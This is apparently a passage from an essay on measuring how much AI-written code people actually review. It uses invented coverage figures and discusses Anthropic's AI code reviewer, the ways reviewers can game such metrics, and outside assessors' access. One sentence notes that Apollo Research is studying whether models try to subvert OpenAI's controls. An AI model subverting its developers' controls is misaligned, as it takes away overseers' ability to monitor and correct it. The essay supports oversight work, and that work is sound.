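| Reviewers read the whole change | 500 | 100,000 | 500 | 500 | 10 (2%) |
| Someone approved it in a batch | 300 | 60,000 | 10 | under 1 | 18 (6%) |
| Nobody approved it | 500 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 30 (6%) |
| Exempt: updates to outside software | 400 | 80,000 | 0 | 0 | 4 (1%) |
| Exempt: files that a tool generates | 300 | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 (3%) |
| **Everything merged** | **2,000** | **400,000** | **510** | **about 500** | **71 (3.6%)** |

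The company could announce coverage of 62% (800 of 1,300) by counting the batches and leaving out the exemptions. A reader with the table can see that people read 500 of the 2,000 changes, or 25%, and can decide whether the exemptions were reasonable. The column for separate acts of approval would have been especially useful in Cigna's case, because one click counts as one act however many items it covers.

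The last column is a version of "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", the ninth metric Chan and colleagues propose. For each piece of AI output, a company would record whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects turned up. For each defect, it would record the severity and whether someone found it during review, before release or after release. It would then report the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find.

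In the invented figures, batch-approved changes are faulty as often as unapproved ones, which suggests that batch approval achieved nothing. Real figures would need more caution, because reviewers may choose to read the riskiest changes, and those could show more defects than the unread ones even if reading helped. Unread changes may also seem to have fewer defects because nobody has examined them since. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking randomly selected outputs. Meta could make the comparison fairer by assigning review at random.

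They rate this metric's feasibility as low to moderate. People can usually agree on whether code has a bug, but may disagree about what counts as a defect in the analysis of an experiment. Tests and monitoring designed around human mistakes may also miss the kinds AI systems make, which would make AI work look better than it is. These are reasons to publish the method along with the number.

### Comments at Anthropic before and after an AI reviewer

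A company can count the reviews that produced substantive comments instead of counting approvals. This measure is harder to inflate, because someone who approves a change without reading it can rarely comment usefully on it. Anthropic's product announcement *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) gives an example. Code output per engineer at the company had tripled in a year, and reviewers were skimming many changes. After Anthropic began running a team of AI agents on nearly every change to look for bugs, the share of changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.

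This is good evidence that more changes now get a real examination of some kind. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, though some may have ignored a bad finding without marking it. The tool once flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer later said they would not have caught it.

But the 54% includes comments by the AI reviewer as well as by people, so it doesn't measure human coverage. Anthropic reports that the tool found issues in 31% of changes under 50 lines and 84% of those over 1,000. Since 54% lies between these figures, the tool could have produced nearly all the substantive comments. People may be commenting as often as before, more often because the tool draws their attention to problems, or less often because they expect it to find everything.

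The earlier 16% did not measure human coverage either. A reviewer who reads a flawless change has nothing substantive to add, so the figure depends partly on how many faults the code contains. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't define "substantive", a distinction that Duma and colleagues had found too hard to make.

Human approval remains a separate step at Anthropic, since the AI reviewer cannot approve changes. A company with a similar tool should report AI reviews in a separate column. It could also publish the share of AI findings that led someone to change the code before merging, which would measure their value better than the number of comments. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* quotes a user who objected that Claude was reviewing code it had written. The objection has some merit, because a model may overlook the same mistake twice, but the login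 example suggests that a second pass can still find things a person would miss.

### Gaming the extra measures

Like coverage, any of these measures could become a target and, under Goodhart's law, become less reliable. Reviewers can leave files open to build up time, paste in comments that sound substantive, or use a script to split one batch approval into 110 clicks. A company can keep its reported defect rate low by not looking for defects.

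It is harder, however, to manipulate several measures at once and keep them consistent. To disguise the Friday batch, the engineer would have to make it look as though reviewers had spent an hour on each of the 110 changes. The records would have to show 110 hours of review, but the reviewers have only 50 hours a week and have already used them. The company would have to invent working hours that don't match its payroll, which would be falsifying records rather than choosing a convenient definition. Chan and colleagues likewise argue that no single metric is enough and that each can make up for weaknesses in the others.

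This defence fails if managers set a target for every column, because staff will then work to hit every target. It is better to attach no rewards to most of the figures and to keep some checks unpredictable. If a colleague with no stake in the result will reread five changes, and the reviewer doesn't know which five, the reviewer has little choice but to read every change properly.

Some columns take much more work to fill in than others. A company's software already records merged changes, lines, exemptions and approvals, so reporting them takes little more than a query. Chan and colleagues expect defect tracking to need the most effort of all their oversight metrics for companies. If the invented company spent an hour on each of 100 randomly chosen changes every quarter, that would take nearly eight hours a week. Adding the five hours for rereading approved changes would bring the total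 to about a quarter of its 50 reviewing hours. That is a lot for a small team, and probably worth it only if customers or regulators rely on the coverage figure. AI review is cheaper. Anthropic put the average cost of its tool at $15 to $25 a change in March, so reviewing all 200 changes would cost at most $5,000 a week.

Measuring reviewer time also raises privacy concerns. Chan and colleagues describe software that would use AI to categorise what is on researchers' screens. They expect employees to have concerns about it and propose reporting only medians and averages across all researchers. The review tool's log of when people open and approve changes is less intrusive because it leaves out the rest of their working day.

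Averages protect individual reviewers but can hide a batch sign-off, as the 19-minute figure did. One compromise is to let an auditor see individual records, with names removed, while managers see only totals for each team. This would also make the data more accurate, since reviewers have less reason to leave files open if their manager can't see how long they spent.

### Whether outside assessors could check the total

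An auditor needs access to the merge records, and AI companies have recently begun to give outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. If that includes the company's code repositories, METR could count merged changes itself and compare the total with any population Anthropic reported. It could also ask engineers which kinds of work never reach the main record, as HMIC asked police forces how crimes reached their records.

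Publishing the answer could be harder. In November METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. The number of changes a company merges is a clue to how fast its work is progressing, so Anthropic might well want to withhold that too.

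METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It can also disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under such terms, METR could report whether a stated population matched the merge records without publishing the total.

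OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company also published in November, names four outside organisations, including METR, that will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Two of them have described their assignments. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Neither assignment includes counting how much AI-written work people review, so OpenAI would probably have to widen either organisation's remit before it could do that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues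 that they fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Assessors could check coverage without a new kind of agreement if companies made it one of their public safety claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. "People review 80% of the code our agents write" is such a claim. To test it, an assessor would need a list of repositories from someone other than the team that calculated the figure, the counting rule in force on each date, and permission to randomly sample all the changes the company merged.
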